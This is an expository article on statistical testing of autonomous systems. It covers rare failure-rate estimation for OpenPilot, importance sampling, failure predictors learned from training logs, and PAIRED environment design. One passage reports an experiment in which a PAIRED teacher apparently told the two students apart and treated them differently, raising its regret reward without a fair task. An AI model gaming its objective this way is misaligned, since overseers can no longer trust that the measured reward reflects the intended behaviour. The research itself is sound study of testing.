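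Random testing did better than splitting for common events. Splitting did better only when the threshold was below about 0.8 seconds, a level that roughly one run in 1,000 fell below. At higher thresholds, a random sample contains plenty of events to count, so splitting uses runs on extra rounds for no benefit.

### One failure in 1,250 miles

About one run in 10,000 failed. The cars averaged roughly 20 m/s, so

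20 m/s × 10 s = 200 metres per run,

10,000 runs × 200 metres = 2,000 km, or about 1,250 miles.

To check their estimates, Norden and colleagues also ran about 160,000 random tests. At this failure rate, only about 16 of them would fail, so the check has a relative error of around 25%. They do plot confidence intervals. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticizes some work for reporting failure rates without any sign of their statistical validity.

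This figure isn't directly comparable with the one police-reported crash per 530,000 miles on US roads, because it includes near misses and assumes that miles driven in short bursts of traffic with five other cars are equivalent to typical highway miles. CARLA had no radar model, although most cars with OpenPilot used radar to help detect other vehicles. The simulation also left out the human driver and the system that checks whether the driver is paying attention. In 2018 Comma AI, which develops OpenPilot, had claimed one disengagement (the human taking over) per hour of driving. At 20 m/s that is once every 45 miles, or about 28 times in 1,250 miles, and some of those takeovers might have prevented the failures.

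When Norden and colleagues reduced the failing levels to two dimensions, they saw four clusters:

| | Low relative speed | High relative speed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct sunlight | Glancing collisions | Hard collisions |
| Rain | Glancing collisions | Hard collisions |

In both kinds of weather, the vision system's estimates of the lane boundaries and the car ahead became uncertain. In one crash, the sun blinded the camera, and the vision system correctly reported high uncertainty about the position of the car ahead. The planner handled this uncertainty badly. The best guess of the other car's position had shifted forward, so the planner accelerated into the car. Separate tests of the two components would have missed this failure, because neither malfunctioned when judged on its own.

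This is much more useful to an engineer than a crash with a car that was trying to ram the planner. The number four should not be taken too seriously, though, because safe runs would probably split by weather too. The base distribution draws cloud cover from two separate ranges, one clear and one overcast.

### What "unbiased" covers

Norden and colleagues describe their estimates as unbiased, meaning that if they repeated the whole procedure many times, the average estimate would approach the true failure probability under their base distribution and in their simulator. They acknowledge that no search algorithm can correct for unrealistic graphics or unrealistic drivers.

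The estimated failure rate can depend heavily on the base distribution, including how often it rains. Suppose 80% of the failures happened in rain, so that the failure rate was about 1.9 in 10,000 in the rain and 0.35 in 10,000 in dry weather. On a road where it rains 5% of the time instead of 42%, the overall rate would be about one in 24,000, less than half the reported one. Given the right weather records, Norden and colleagues could recalculate the rate for such a road from their existing runs, but they could not do so for night driving, which they never simulated.

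Errors in the simulator are harder to correct. OpenPilot's failures depended on how its vision network reacted to CARLA's rendering of glare and rain, and a real camera may produce quite different images. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (a different group from the one that studied cut-ins), split the gap between a simulated estimate and a road estimate into three parts:

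gap = sampling error in simulation + simulator bias + sampling error on the road.

More simulated runs reduce the first part, more road data reduces the last, and only a better simulator reduces the bias. They suggest testing a simulator by checking whether the two estimates agree. In their invented example, 17 of 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 of 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%) end in a near miss. They require 95% confidence that the estimates differ by less than two percentage points, and the simulator fails because the confidence is only 83%.

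Checking the simulator against road data works for near misses, but not for events as rare as OpenPilot's failures. At one failure in 10,000, a sample of 500 road scenarios would contain no failures 95% of the time. A simulator that wrongly produced no failures would then match the sample perfectly. Zhao and colleagues recognise this problem and say testers would also need evidence about the quality of the simulator's physics and development.

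If the search misses a kind of failure, a single estimate of the failure rate will usually be too low, even with a perfect simulator and base distribution.

In *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) extend their earlier proof about this to cases where the missed region is the larger one. If the system fails above +4 or below −3 on a standard bell curve, a tester who centres the proposal on +4 will report a failure probability of about 0.00003. The true probability is about 0.0014, more than 40 times higher.

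Splitting can also miss failures. The perturbed copies may stay near one group of survivors and never reach the others. In *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, Kanjilal and Bect (2026) identify this as a cause of inaccurate estimates. The score can also fail to show that a run is close to failure. If a camera fails suddenly in low sun, runs with slightly higher sun may look perfectly safe, and splitting will discard them in the first round.

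The 2018 study shows signs of such an underestimate. O'Kelly and colleagues compared the cross-entropy method with random testing on two driving policies, each at four danger thresholds. The cross-entropy method's weighted estimate was lower in seven of the eight comparisons. For the policy that drove from camera images, it was 0.00019 at one threshold, while random testing gave 0.00043. The estimates for each policy share the same runs and have wide error bars, so this is weak evidence at best.

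Innes and Ramamoorthy (2024), in *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations*, found much larger errors. They simulated a lane change in which only the car's perception errors were random, and estimated how often the car would break four traffic rules.

| Traffic rule | 100,000 random runs | Splitting | Cross-entropy method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 0.0091 | 0.0088 | 0.000007 |
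| Keep traffic flowing | 0.0036 | 0.0047 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Don't brake unnecessarily | 0.0020 | 0.0015 | 8 × 10⁻²² |
| Don't outpace traffic to the left | 0.00005 | 0.00035 | 0 |

For the traffic-flow rule, the cross-entropy method produced more and more violations as it trained while its estimate of their probability fell, apparently because it had learned to generate violations that almost never happen. Splitting did well on the first three rules but overestimated the probability of the rarest violation by a factor of seven. The reference value for that rule is itself imprecise, because the 100,000 random runs contained only about five violations of it.

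### Later methods

Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, replaced the hard thresholds of splitting with a gradual penalty in 2020. Their method samples each level θ with a probability proportional to

b(θ) × exp(−β × max(0, f(θ) − γ)),

where b is the base probability, f the safety score and γ the failure threshold. At β = 0 this is the base distribution. As β rises, safe levels become less likely but don't disappear at once. The method also uses the gradient of the score, which shows how to change the parameters to make a run more dangerous, and uses normalizing flows to make awkwardly shaped regions easier to explore.

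For the same number of simulations, neural bridge sampling had a lower error than splitting and random testing on all six of Sinha and colleagues' test problems. One problem was MountainCar, a toy task in which an underpowered car must climb a hill. Its failures lie in a thin, curved region of the parameter space, and splitting had more than twice the error of random testing there. Other researchers had formally verified the controller, but only for a car that starts at rest. When Sinha and colleagues gave the car a small random starting speed, it failed about 16 times in a million.

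They also compared two agents on a simulated racetrack. The agents' average rewards were almost identical, 903 and 899, but one had a catastrophically low score about 25 times in a million and the other about 9.5 times.

Arief and colleagues respond to missed failures by estimating an upper bound on the failure rate instead of the rate itself. They train a classifier to draw a boundary loose enough to contain every failure, then use importance sampling to estimate the probability of everything inside it. A poor classifier makes the bound too high but still valid. The guarantee requires that making a failing level more extreme in any parameter never makes it safe. This assumption is reasonable for a gap and a closing speed, but very hard to justify for the 404 network weights in the OpenPilot study, since there is no reason to think a larger weight means a more dangerous driver.

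The largest gains in efficiency come from Feng, Sun and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, which appeared in *Nature* in 2023. They control the surrounding cars throughout a run, choosing a manoeuvre every 0.1 seconds. A run's importance weight is then a product of ratios, one for each choice:

weight = ∏ (natural probability of the manoeuvre ÷ probability used in the test).

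Long products like this quickly become extremely large or small. If a search doubled the probability of its chosen manoeuvre at 100 steps in a row, the run would have a weight of about 10⁻³⁰. Feng and colleagues therefore let the traffic behave naturally almost all the time, which keeps most of the ratios at or near one. At critical moments, a neural network sets the probability that the most dangerous nearby car makes an adversarial move. Uneventful time steps would obscure what the network needs to learn, so they remove these steps, more than 99% of the total, and train it only on the critical moments, which is why the method is called "dense" reinforcement learning.

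On a simulated two-lane highway, the tested car crashed in 0.32% of runs, about 20,000 times its rate in natural traffic. After weighting, the estimated crash rate matched the natural rate of 1.58 per ten million runs. Reaching a set precision took about 91,000 runs, compared with 190 million in natural traffic. Feng and colleagues could check the estimate against 234 million runs in natural traffic, which contained about 37 crashes.

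They also drove a real car on two test tracks among virtual traffic and reached the same precision after 156 and 117 tests. They estimate that natural traffic would have required over 20 million tests on each track. They could not check these two results directly, so confidence in them rests on the sample's own error estimate, which can be low even when the search has missed something. An earlier variant of their training method underestimated the crash rate. It collected training data with the same policy it was improving, and they fixed the problem by collecting the data with a separate, unchanging policy.

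Feng and colleagues also use "unbiased" to mean agreement with their model of natural traffic. That model comes from large driving datasets, but it leaves out weather, which was involved in all four of OpenPilot's failure clusters.

### The risk that remains after testing

Many companies test a list of difficult scenarios and stop when they have covered enough of it. Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue that even 100% coverage leaves the remaining risk unknown, because coverage measures which situations the tester has tried, not how often the car will fail in use. To get an overall failure rate, the tester has to weight the failure rate in each scenario type by that type's share of driving.

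Norden and colleagues estimated the failure rate for one type of driving, daytime traffic on a single kilometre of highway. Calculating the overall rate also requires the failure rate for every other type and the share of driving that each type makes up. Those shares change over time, for example when a city builds new roads.

Finding and fixing more faults doesn't necessarily make a car much safer either. Zhao and colleagues cite an old study of IBM software, in which over 60% of faults would each have caused a failure only once in 5,000 years of use. Fixing hundreds of such faults can leave the failure rate almost unchanged.

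They use a simple model to compare random testing with testing on selected scenarios. A car has one fault, which causes a failure in a share q of ordinary scenarios, and engineers remove it completely if any of t tests reveals it. The expected failure rate afterwards is q(1 − q)ᵗ for random testing, and q(1 − d)ᵗ for selected scenarios that each reveal the fault with probability d. Selection is therefore better whenever d is greater than q. With q = 0.0001 and 10,000 tests, random testing misses the fault 37% of the time, while selected tests with d = 0.001 almost never miss it.

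But selection can also lower the chance of finding a fault. Suppose a company divides 10,000 tests equally among 1,000 scenario types, and the fault occurs only in a type that makes up 20% of driving. The company tests that type ten times, while random testing would test it about 2,000 times. If the type instead occurs once in a million scenarios, the company still tests it ten times, and random testing would most likely never test it.

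## Predicting failures from weaker versions of the same agent

Selecting tests helps only if the tester can tell which levels are likely to reveal a fault. The training log of a reinforcement learning agent can help identify these levels, because it contains many failures by earlier, weaker versions of the agent. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, used such logs to train a *failure predictor*, a neural network that estimates the chance that an agent will fail on a given level. They used the predictor both to search for failures and to estimate how often the agent fails.

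Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind tried this on two tasks. In the car-racing simulator TORCS, a level is the shape of the track, and the agent fails if it hits a wall. In the other task, a level is the starting pose of a simulated humanoid, which has to stay standing and fails if its head drops below 0.7 metres. The researchers took the poses from recordings of another trained agent and left out every recording that ended in a fall, so that the humanoid could recover from any starting pose.

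### Learning from an agent's past

Uesato and colleagues recorded only whether each run ended in failure. Multilevel splitting and the cross-entropy method usually need a score, such as time to collision, that measures how close each safe run came to failure. With a pass-or-fail signal, a humanoid that nearly toppled gets the same score as one that stood still, so nothing guides the search until it finds a failure. A typical humanoid in the study fell once in 110,000 runs, so a batch of 1,000 runs would contain a fall less than 1% of the time. Collecting enough falls to train a predictor would have taken far more runs than the roughly 300,000 used to train the agent.

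Earlier versions of the agent fell much more often. The predictor learned to predict whether each logged run had failed. Its inputs were the level, how far training had progressed, and how much random noise the agent was adding to its actions to explore. Uesato and colleagues discarded the start of training, when the agent fails very often, and kept the last 150,000 driving runs and the last 200,000 humanoid runs.

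This works only if weak and strong versions fail in related ways. In the simplest case, the chance of failure is a product,

F(θ, a) = g(θ) × h(a),

where g is the difficulty of level θ and h is the weakness of version a. If an early version fails 100 times as often as the final one, its runs supply 100 times as many failures from which to learn g. The final version's h remains hard to learn, but this does little harm, since an error in h multiplies every prediction by the same factor. It doesn't change which level has the highest prediction, and it cancels out when the tester turns the predictions into sampling probabilities. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that real agents do not follow this formula exactly.

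Many tasks have a natural measure of how close a run came to failure, so training a predictor on pass-or-fail results is partly a choice. *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) compares a predictor trained on pass-or-fail results with one trained on closeness to failure, such as how close a humanoid's torso came to the height that counts as a fall. In a test on fairly robust agents, the predictor trained on closeness to failure led to 12 failures per 100 generated levels for the humanoid and 10 for a driving agent, while the pass-or-fail predictor led to 3 for each. On a parking task, both predictors led to 3.

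### Where to search and where to sample

If F were known exactly, the quickest way to find one failure would be to run the agent on the level with the highest chance of failure until it failed. Uesato and colleagues had only a prediction, f, which might be badly wrong where it was highest. They therefore drew 1,000 tracks or 10,000 poses from the base distribution, ran the agent on the one with the highest f, and repeated this with new candidates until the agent failed.

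Estimating the failure rate calls for a different rule: sample each level in proportion to its base probability times the *square root* of F. To see why, suppose that the tester draws levels from q(θ) and counts each failure as b(θ)/q(θ), its importance weight. The agent fails on θ with probability F(θ), so the average squared count is

Σ q(θ) F(θ) [b(θ)/q(θ)]² = Σ b(θ)² F(θ) / q(θ).

The variance is this sum minus p². Since p does not depend on q, the best q is the one that makes the sum smallest. Moving a little probability from one level to another changes the sum in proportion to the difference between their values of b²F/q². At the minimum no such move can help, so b²F/q² must be the same for every level, which means that

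q(θ) ∝ b(θ) √F(θ).

Uesato and colleagues prove this with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. *Importance Sampling and its Optimality for Stochastic Simulation Models* (2017) had already addressed the general problem of finding the best sampling density for simulators with random outcomes.

If every level either always passes or always fails, F is 0 or 1, so the square root changes nothing and the rule gives the perfect proposal, which draws only failing levels. The square root matters a great deal when luck affects the outcome. For the invented car, b√F is about 0.00045 for tight cut-ins and 0.01 for ordinary ones, so the best split draws tight ones only about 4% of the time. Sampling in proportion to bF would draw them 67% of the time and need as many runs as plain random testing. These two methods need the same number of runs whenever every level has some chance of failure, because q = bF/p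 and q = b both make the sum equal to p.

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), which applies learned proposals to language models, gives bF as the proposal with the lowest variance. This is correct only if the agent is equally likely to fail on every level where it can fail.

In practice, the estimate takes four steps:

1. Draw a level from the base distribution and compute f.
2. Keep the level with probability √f. Otherwise, draw another.
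3. Run the agent on the level, and if it fails, add 1/√f to a running total.
4. After the last run, divide the total by the number of runs and multiply by the average of √f over a large number of new draws from the base distribution.

Only step 3 runs the agent, so rejecting even a large number of levels takes little compute. The estimate is unbiased as long as f never reaches zero, but a poor predictor makes it noisy.

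### Five runs instead of a thousand

| | Random testing | With the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Runs to a first failure, driving | 1,000 | 5 |
| Runs to a first failure, humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |
| Runs for an estimate within a factor of three, driving | 11,000 | 750 |
| Runs for an estimate within a factor of three, humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The figures for a first failure are medians over five agents. The savings in time are smaller than the savings in runs because the predictor takes time to train. Finding a humanoid's first fall took on average 77 hours with random testing and 6 minutes with the predictor, plus 70 minutes to train it. Including training, the search was 61 times faster for the humanoid and 27 times faster for driving.

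Estimation improved much less than search, by a factor of about 15 for driving and 34 for the humanoid. An estimate has to cover every kind of failure that contributes to the rate, while a search can stop at the easiest failure to find. The accuracy standard was also loose, requiring 95% of repeated estimates to fall within a factor of three of the true rate. If the true rate is one in 110,000, any estimate from one in 330,000 to one in 37,000 meets it.

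The evidence for these estimates is strong because Uesato and colleagues measured the true rates separately, with 5 million random driving runs and 20 million humanoid runs. If the predictor had missed a large group of failures, the estimates would have been lower than the measured rates. A company that tests physical robots could not make this comparison.

Uesato and colleagues also used the estimates to choose the most reliable of 50 versions of a humanoid agent, saved at regular intervals during training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of the versions, so the choice among those 36 had to be made at random. Testing with the predictor soon exposed failures in the weak versions, and the version selected this way was more than three times as reliable as the one selected by random testing. The final version would also have been a poor choice, because reliability rose and fell during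 training. Uesato and colleagues established this by running each version 160,000 times, which took 231 CPU-days in total.

### Replaying old failures

A simpler way to use the log is to run the finished agent on every level it failed during training, starting with the most recent. For the humanoids, this took a median of about 10,000 runs to find the first fall, while random testing took eleven times as many.

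But one of the five humanoids never fell from any of the recorded failure poses, although it still fell from others. In driving, replay found no failures. Uesato and colleagues had trained the cars on unusually sharp bends, so fewer than 20 of the tracks recorded as failures could occur under the base distribution. The finished cars drove all of those safely.

An agent trains on the levels in its log, so it has had the most chance to improve on those levels. It may learn to recover from one recorded pose and still fall from a slightly different one. Replay only uses recorded levels, so it can never test the second pose, but a predictor can give that pose a high failure score because it resembles the first.

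In *DreamTest*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly recorded failures go out of date. They took logs from three agents: one parked a car, one kept a humanoid upright and one drove a small car called DonkeyCar. They then ran the finished agents again on most of the logged levels.

| | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels run again | 4,547 | 10,658 | 5,162 |
| Failed in the log, passed now | 71 | 439 | 227 |
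| Passed in the log, failed now | 20 | 406 | 291 |

Roughly 60% of the old failures for parking and the humanoid, and nearly 40% for DonkeyCar, had become passes. Replay would also have missed the levels in the last row, which the agents had passed in training. Not all of these changes come from learning. Xu and colleagues ran each level only once, and for the humanoid about as many levels changed from pass to fail as from fail to pass, as would happen if the changes were due to luck.

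Replay can still work well when the finished agent has obvious weaknesses. On Biagiola and Tonella's parking task, replay found 31 failures, more than the 27 from their best search. Against a more robust parking agent, which they trained on easier levels, replay found only one failure, no better than random testing.

### When the finished agent fails in new ways

If the finished agent's failures look nothing like those of earlier versions, the predictor gives the wrong levels the highest ratings. Suppose an agent always fails on one kind of track, which makes up one level in 1,000, and no earlier version failed there. The predictor gives these tracks an f of 0.0001 and all others 0.01. A search that always tests the highest-rated of 1,000 candidates will practically never try one of these tracks, so it could run forever without finding a failure.

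The estimate of the failure rate also gets worse. Sampling by the square root of f draws the bad tracks about once in 10,000 runs, ten times less often than random testing would. With 750 runs, the tester sees no failure 93% of the time and reports a rate of zero. In most of the other cases, the tester sees one failure, which has a weight of about 10, and reports a rate of 1.3%, thirteen times too high. With 750 runs of random testing, the tester would see at least one failure about half the time.

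Uesato and colleagues describe some protections. A predictor trained on weaker agents tends to overestimate the danger, so it rules out fewer levels. For the humanoid, they used a network that compares each pose with similar ones in the log and predicts a higher chance of failure when the log has no similar poses. They also suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones and using the random estimate if it rests on several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing, but it doesn't help when failures are so rare that random testing finds none, which is when a tester most needs the predictor.

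Xu and colleagues provide some direct evidence that old and new failures are related. They trained predictors on outcomes from the log and tested them on held-out levels, first against the logged outcomes and then against the finished agent's. Their own predictor's accuracy, measured as the chance that it ranks a random failing level above a random passing one, fell only from 83% to 82% for parking and stayed at about 80% for the humanoid and 83% for DonkeyCar. These finished agents failed on 1% to 13% of levels, so the result may not hold for an agent that fails once in 110,000 runs.

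### Later predictors and learned proposals

Later work on search has mostly changed how testers use the predictor. Uesato and colleagues picked the best of a random set of candidates. Biagiola and Tonella's tool, Indago, starts from a candidate and alters it repeatedly to raise the predicted chance of failure. Across 100 generated levels, a genetic algorithm that started from recorded failures found 27 failures in parking, 4 for the humanoid and 42 in driving. Picking from random candidates found 13, 1 and 5.

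The predictors behind these results were poor classifiers. The one for driving caught only 12% of the failures in its test data, and three-quarters of its alarms were false. They were still usable for search because the simulator checks every proposed level. Biagiola and Tonella continued training the agents on the failing levels, and the agents learned to solve them, so the failures were avoidable. However, Indago keeps no importance weights, so its counts can't be used to estimate the failure rate.

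Failure counts may be inflated by near-copies. When Xu and colleagues paired their predictor with a genetic algorithm on DonkeyCar, the search found about 37 failures per 50 runs, but 33 of them were exact copies of failures in the log. They therefore count only new failures. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) addresses the problem by making the search favour varied levels as well as dangerous ones.

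DreamTest's predictor is a *world model*, a network that predicts a run step by step. Given a level, it predicts the agent's next action, what the agent will observe, and whether the run will end in failure at that step. It scores the level by averaging the result over several predicted runs. With 50 real simulator runs, the best version found 14.5 new failures in parking (against 11.2 for the best rival predictor), 21.5 for the humanoid (against 17.6) and 12.2 for DonkeyCar (against 6.8). The difference for the humanoid was not statistically significant. Xu and colleagues use the scores only to rank levels and do not estimate failure rates.

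For estimation, *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) replaced the single choice of a starting level with a choice at every step of the run. In its test, a controller balanced a pendulum against random pushes and failed about twice in 100,000 runs. A neural network learned which pushes to make more likely, given the pendulum's current angle and speed. The network had no weaker controllers to learn from, so it used a graded score and a gradually rising threshold, much as splitting does.

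After 50,000 runs, random testing's estimate of the failure rate was off by about 100% on average. The best learned method was off by 10%, but only when it used two networks. A single network learned to push the pendulum over in one direction and missed falls in the other, so its estimate was half the true rate. Corso and colleagues also report that their methods fail when each step has many separate disturbances to choose.

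In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) train their predictor on the current agent's own runs. They therefore don't have to assume that weaker versions' failures help predict the current agent's, but the current agent must fail often enough to supply examples. They sample levels from a defensive mixture, so every level keeps a nonzero chance of being chosen. Their main purpose is to collect training data, but they also use importance weights to estimate failure rates. For a real robot arm picking up a banana, the estimated rate fell from 11.15% to 3.72% after further training. Each estimate rests on 50 trials with very uneven weights, which together carry about as much information as 12 equally weighted trials.

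## PAIRED: mazes chosen to maximise regret

The CRASH planner and the banana-picking robot arm were both retrained using hard levels. In 2020 Dennis and colleagues defined this kind of training as a general problem, unsupervised environment design, and proposed a method for it called PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design). In PAIRED, a teacher learns to build mazes that maximise the student's regret, and the student trains on them.

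### Three ways to choose a level

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning task by its states, the agent's actions and observations, how each action changes the state, and the reward. Dennis and colleagues add a set Θ of free parameters, which affect how the state changes and can take new values at every time step. A teacher is a function Λ that takes the student's current policy π and returns a probability distribution Λ(π) over levels.

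Some older training methods also fit this definition. Each corresponds to a rule from decision theory for choosing when the probabilities of the outcomes are unknown.

| Teacher | Level it chooses | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | Any level, with equal probability | Laplace's insufficient reason: treat all cases as equally likely and maximise the average |
| Minimax training | The level with the student's lowest return | Wald's maximin: make the worst outcome as good as possible |
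| PAIRED | The level with the student's highest regret | Savage's minimax regret: make the largest regret as small as possible |

In Dennis and colleagues' mazes, an agent that reaches the goal gets a reward of 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ step limit), and an agent that fails gets 0. The three mazes below are invented examples with a limit of 250 steps.

| Maze | Student's mean return | Best possible return | Regret |
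|---|---|---|---|
| Walls seal off the goal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open room, goal 25 steps away | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0 |
| Winding corridor, goal 50 steps away, student succeeds once in ten attempts | 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.74 |

Domain randomisation picks each of the three mazes equally often, so the student spends two-thirds of its training on mazes where it cannot improve. Minimax training picks the sealed maze, where the student learns nothing, while PAIRED picks the corridor, the only maze where the student can improve.

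### A second student to estimate regret

Calculating regret requires the best possible return on each maze, which is usually unknown. PAIRED estimates it with a second student. Dennis and colleagues call the student they want to train the *protagonist*, the second student the *antagonist* and the teacher the *adversary*. One round of training has four steps:

1. The teacher places the agent, the goal and up to 50 wall blocks on a grid of 13 × 13 tiles, one object at a time.
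2. The protagonist and the antagonist each make several attempts at the maze.
3. The estimated regret is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's mean return.
4. All three learn from the result. The teacher and the antagonist train to raise the estimated regret, and the protagonist trains to lower it.

If the antagonist's returns are 0, 0.82, 0.80 and 0, and the protagonist's are 0, 0, 0 and 0.78, the estimate is 0.82 − 0.195, or about 0.63. On a sealed maze both students score 0, so the teacher gets no reward for building one.

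Each student can change the regret estimate only through its own return, so it can train on the ordinary reward instead of the regret. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) describes PAIRED with students trained on the ordinary reward. Dennis and colleagues tried both versions, and the students that trained on the ordinary reward learned to solve more complex mazes, probably because the other student's luck adds noise to the regret.

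Using the antagonist's best attempt instead of its average can also make the regret estimate more accurate. Suppose both students solve a maze half the time and earn 0.8 when they do. Their average returns are equal, so comparing averages would give a regret of zero. With four attempts each, the antagonist's best return averages 0.75 and the estimated regret is 0.35, close to the true value of 0.4 for a maze that a perfect agent would always solve.

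The bonus for speed steers the teacher towards easy mazes. If the protagonist fails on two mazes that the antagonist solves in 10 and 75 steps, the regret is 0.96 on the first and 0.73 on the second. The teacher therefore gets the most reward from the easiest maze that the protagonist can't yet solve. Once the protagonist learns to solve it, the regret disappears and the teacher has to find a harder maze. In Dennis and colleagues' experiments, the mazes that students could solve kept getting longer during training with PAIRED but not with the other methods.

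This process needs some solvable mazes to start from. Dennis and colleagues also tried a teacher that went through the grid tile by tile and could place any number of walls. Its students solved mazes with an average path of about 2 steps, compared with 15 for the design above. The researchers suspect that the untrained teacher built mostly impossible mazes, so neither student could learn and the regret stayed at zero.

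### What the theorems guarantee

Dennis and colleagues prove that minimising the largest regret gives an agent that succeeds on every solvable level if two conditions hold. A single policy must be able to succeed on all of those levels, and the gap C between the lowest reward for success and the highest reward for failure must be larger than the spread of rewards within either group. On any level, the policy that succeeds wherever possible and the best policy for that level either both succeed or both fail, so the first policy's regret is always below C. A policy that fails on a solvable level has a regret of at least C there, so it can't be the one that minimises the largest regret.

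The maze reward does not meet the second condition. Successes earn between 0.1 and almost 1, while the gap between the slowest success and a failure is only 0.1. Suppose one agent solves every maze but once takes 225 steps where 10 would do, so its largest regret is 0.77. Another agent solves every other maze quickly but fails one that needs 75 steps, so its largest regret is 0.73. The second agent is better under minimax regret, even though it fails a maze. A flat reward of 1 for any success would fix this, but it would also remove the bonus that steers the teacher towards easy mazes.

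The second theorem assumes that PAIRED's three players reach a *Nash equilibrium*, in which none of them can gain by changing only its own strategy. If the teacher and antagonist also can't gain by changing their strategies together, the protagonist's largest regret is as small as possible.

The condition about changing together is necessary. Suppose the teacher always builds sealed mazes and neither student can solve any maze. This is a Nash equilibrium, because a student that learned to navigate would still fail on the sealed maze, and if the teacher built an open room instead, both students would fail there too. The teacher and antagonist could gain only by changing together. Without this condition, Dennis and colleagues prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level, which is also true of two students that always fail.

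Neither theorem shows that training will reach an equilibrium. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) argue in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* that it probably won't. The proofs assume a finite list of deterministic policies, but PAIRED trains neural networks that choose actions partly at random, and the minimax theorem behind the second proof does not hold for the networks' parameters.

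Monette and colleagues replace the teacher network with a fixed set of levels and a probability for each, and prove that training then converges to an approximate local equilibrium, where small changes no longer help either side. In their experiments, they drop some of the proof's assumptions because performance was better without them. *SPADE* (2026) extends the idea to a reasoning agent and generated executable environments, and proves that regret is zero on every environment, but only at equilibrium.

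### Tests on mazes and a hopping robot

Dennis and colleagues trained five agents with each method and gave each agent ten attempts at hand-designed mazes that it had never seen. These are the results for the two hardest:

| Test maze | PAIRED | Minimax training | Random levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | 40% | 10% | 0% |
| Maze | 18% | 0% | 0% |

The 18% is a rough figure, based on nine successes in 50 attempts. Each test also uses a single layout that a person designed to be difficult, so neither row measures typical performance.

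Later results for PAIRED are weaker. Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, trained it on mazes with 25 blocks and measured 27% on Labyrinth and 0% on Maze. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, write that methods with a trained teacher, such as PAIRED, still tend to do worse than methods that replay hard levels saved from a random generator.

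Dennis and colleagues also tested PAIRED on a simulated one-legged hopping robot. The teacher applied extra torque to each joint at every time step, and the researchers raised the limit on this torque from 10% to 100% of the robot's own strength over 300 training rounds. At the 100% limit, the minimax teacher drove the robot's return to zero and kept it there for the rest of training. PAIRED's teacher earns a reward only if the antagonist can still hop, so the task stayed feasible. PAIRED's agents also coped better when the robot's mass and the friction changed.

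In this experiment, the teacher could see only the time step, and both students received the same torques. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an unpublished experiment by Dennis and colleagues in which the teacher could change a joint's resistance while the agent moved. The teacher appeared to recognise which student it was facing. It used stronger forces against the protagonist and made the task easier for the antagonist, so the estimated regret rose although the two students no longer faced the same task. Dennis and colleagues never fully worked out how the teacher told the students apart, but it may have used differences in the states they moved through. The teacher can't treat the students differently in the mazes, because it finishes each maze before either student enters it.

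### When both students fail

A NeurIPS reviewer of Dennis and colleagues' paper objected that the antagonist would make the regret estimates systematically wrong, since there is little reason to expect it to be better than the protagonist. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a specific case. On a hard but solvable level, the protagonist and antagonist both fail at first, so the estimated regret is zero when the true regret is high.

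Mead and colleagues give an example with mazes that contain a key and a locked door. In most random mazes, the agent can ignore both and walk to the goal, but in a few, the door blocks the only route. If neither student has learned to fetch the key, both score zero on those few, and the teacher gets the same reward as for a sealed maze.

Dennis and colleagues tried to strengthen the antagonist by taking the best performer from a population of agents, or by letting the two students swap roles depending on which was doing better. Both methods did worse than a fixed antagonist, perhaps because the teacher and antagonist could no longer coordinate. FARR trains an agent to solve each level as well as possible before calculating the regret. This makes the estimate more accurate but takes far more computing.

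Mead and colleagues score levels without an antagonist, using the student's own predictions of its future reward. A level gets a high score if an attempt turned out much worse than the highest of these predictions. They also give a score of zero to any level the student has never solved, because the predictions can be too optimistic on impossible levels. The student must therefore still solve a locked-door maze once by luck before the maze can get a high score.

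### Unstable teachers

Mediratta and colleagues explain why PAIRED's teacher is hard to train. The teacher receives a reward only after it has built a whole maze, so it is hard to work out which blocks contributed to the reward. The students also keep changing, so a maze that earned a high reward may later earn nothing. The teacher often converged on a narrow range of designs, and in one set of experiments its mazes became emptier as training went on.

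In a car-racing task, the protagonist fell behind the antagonist and never caught up. The teacher could earn a reward from very simple tracks, because the antagonist could drive them and the protagonist couldn't. The teacher is supposed to move on once the protagonist learns the easiest unsolved level, but the protagonist still failed on simple round tracks after 5 million training steps.

Mediratta and colleagues tried two main changes. An *entropy bonus* rewards the teacher and students for varying their choices, and *behavioural cloning* trains the protagonist to copy the antagonist's actions. They compared these with Robust PLR, which picks hard levels from random ones without needing an antagonist. The table shows success rates after training on mazes with 25 blocks.

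| Method | Labyrinth | Maze | Mean over 12 test mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 27% | 0% | 24% |
| With entropy bonus | 28% | 11% | 45% |
| With cloning | 0% | 0% | 18% |
| With both | 77% | 26% | 59% |
| Robust PLR | 66% | 40% | 64% |

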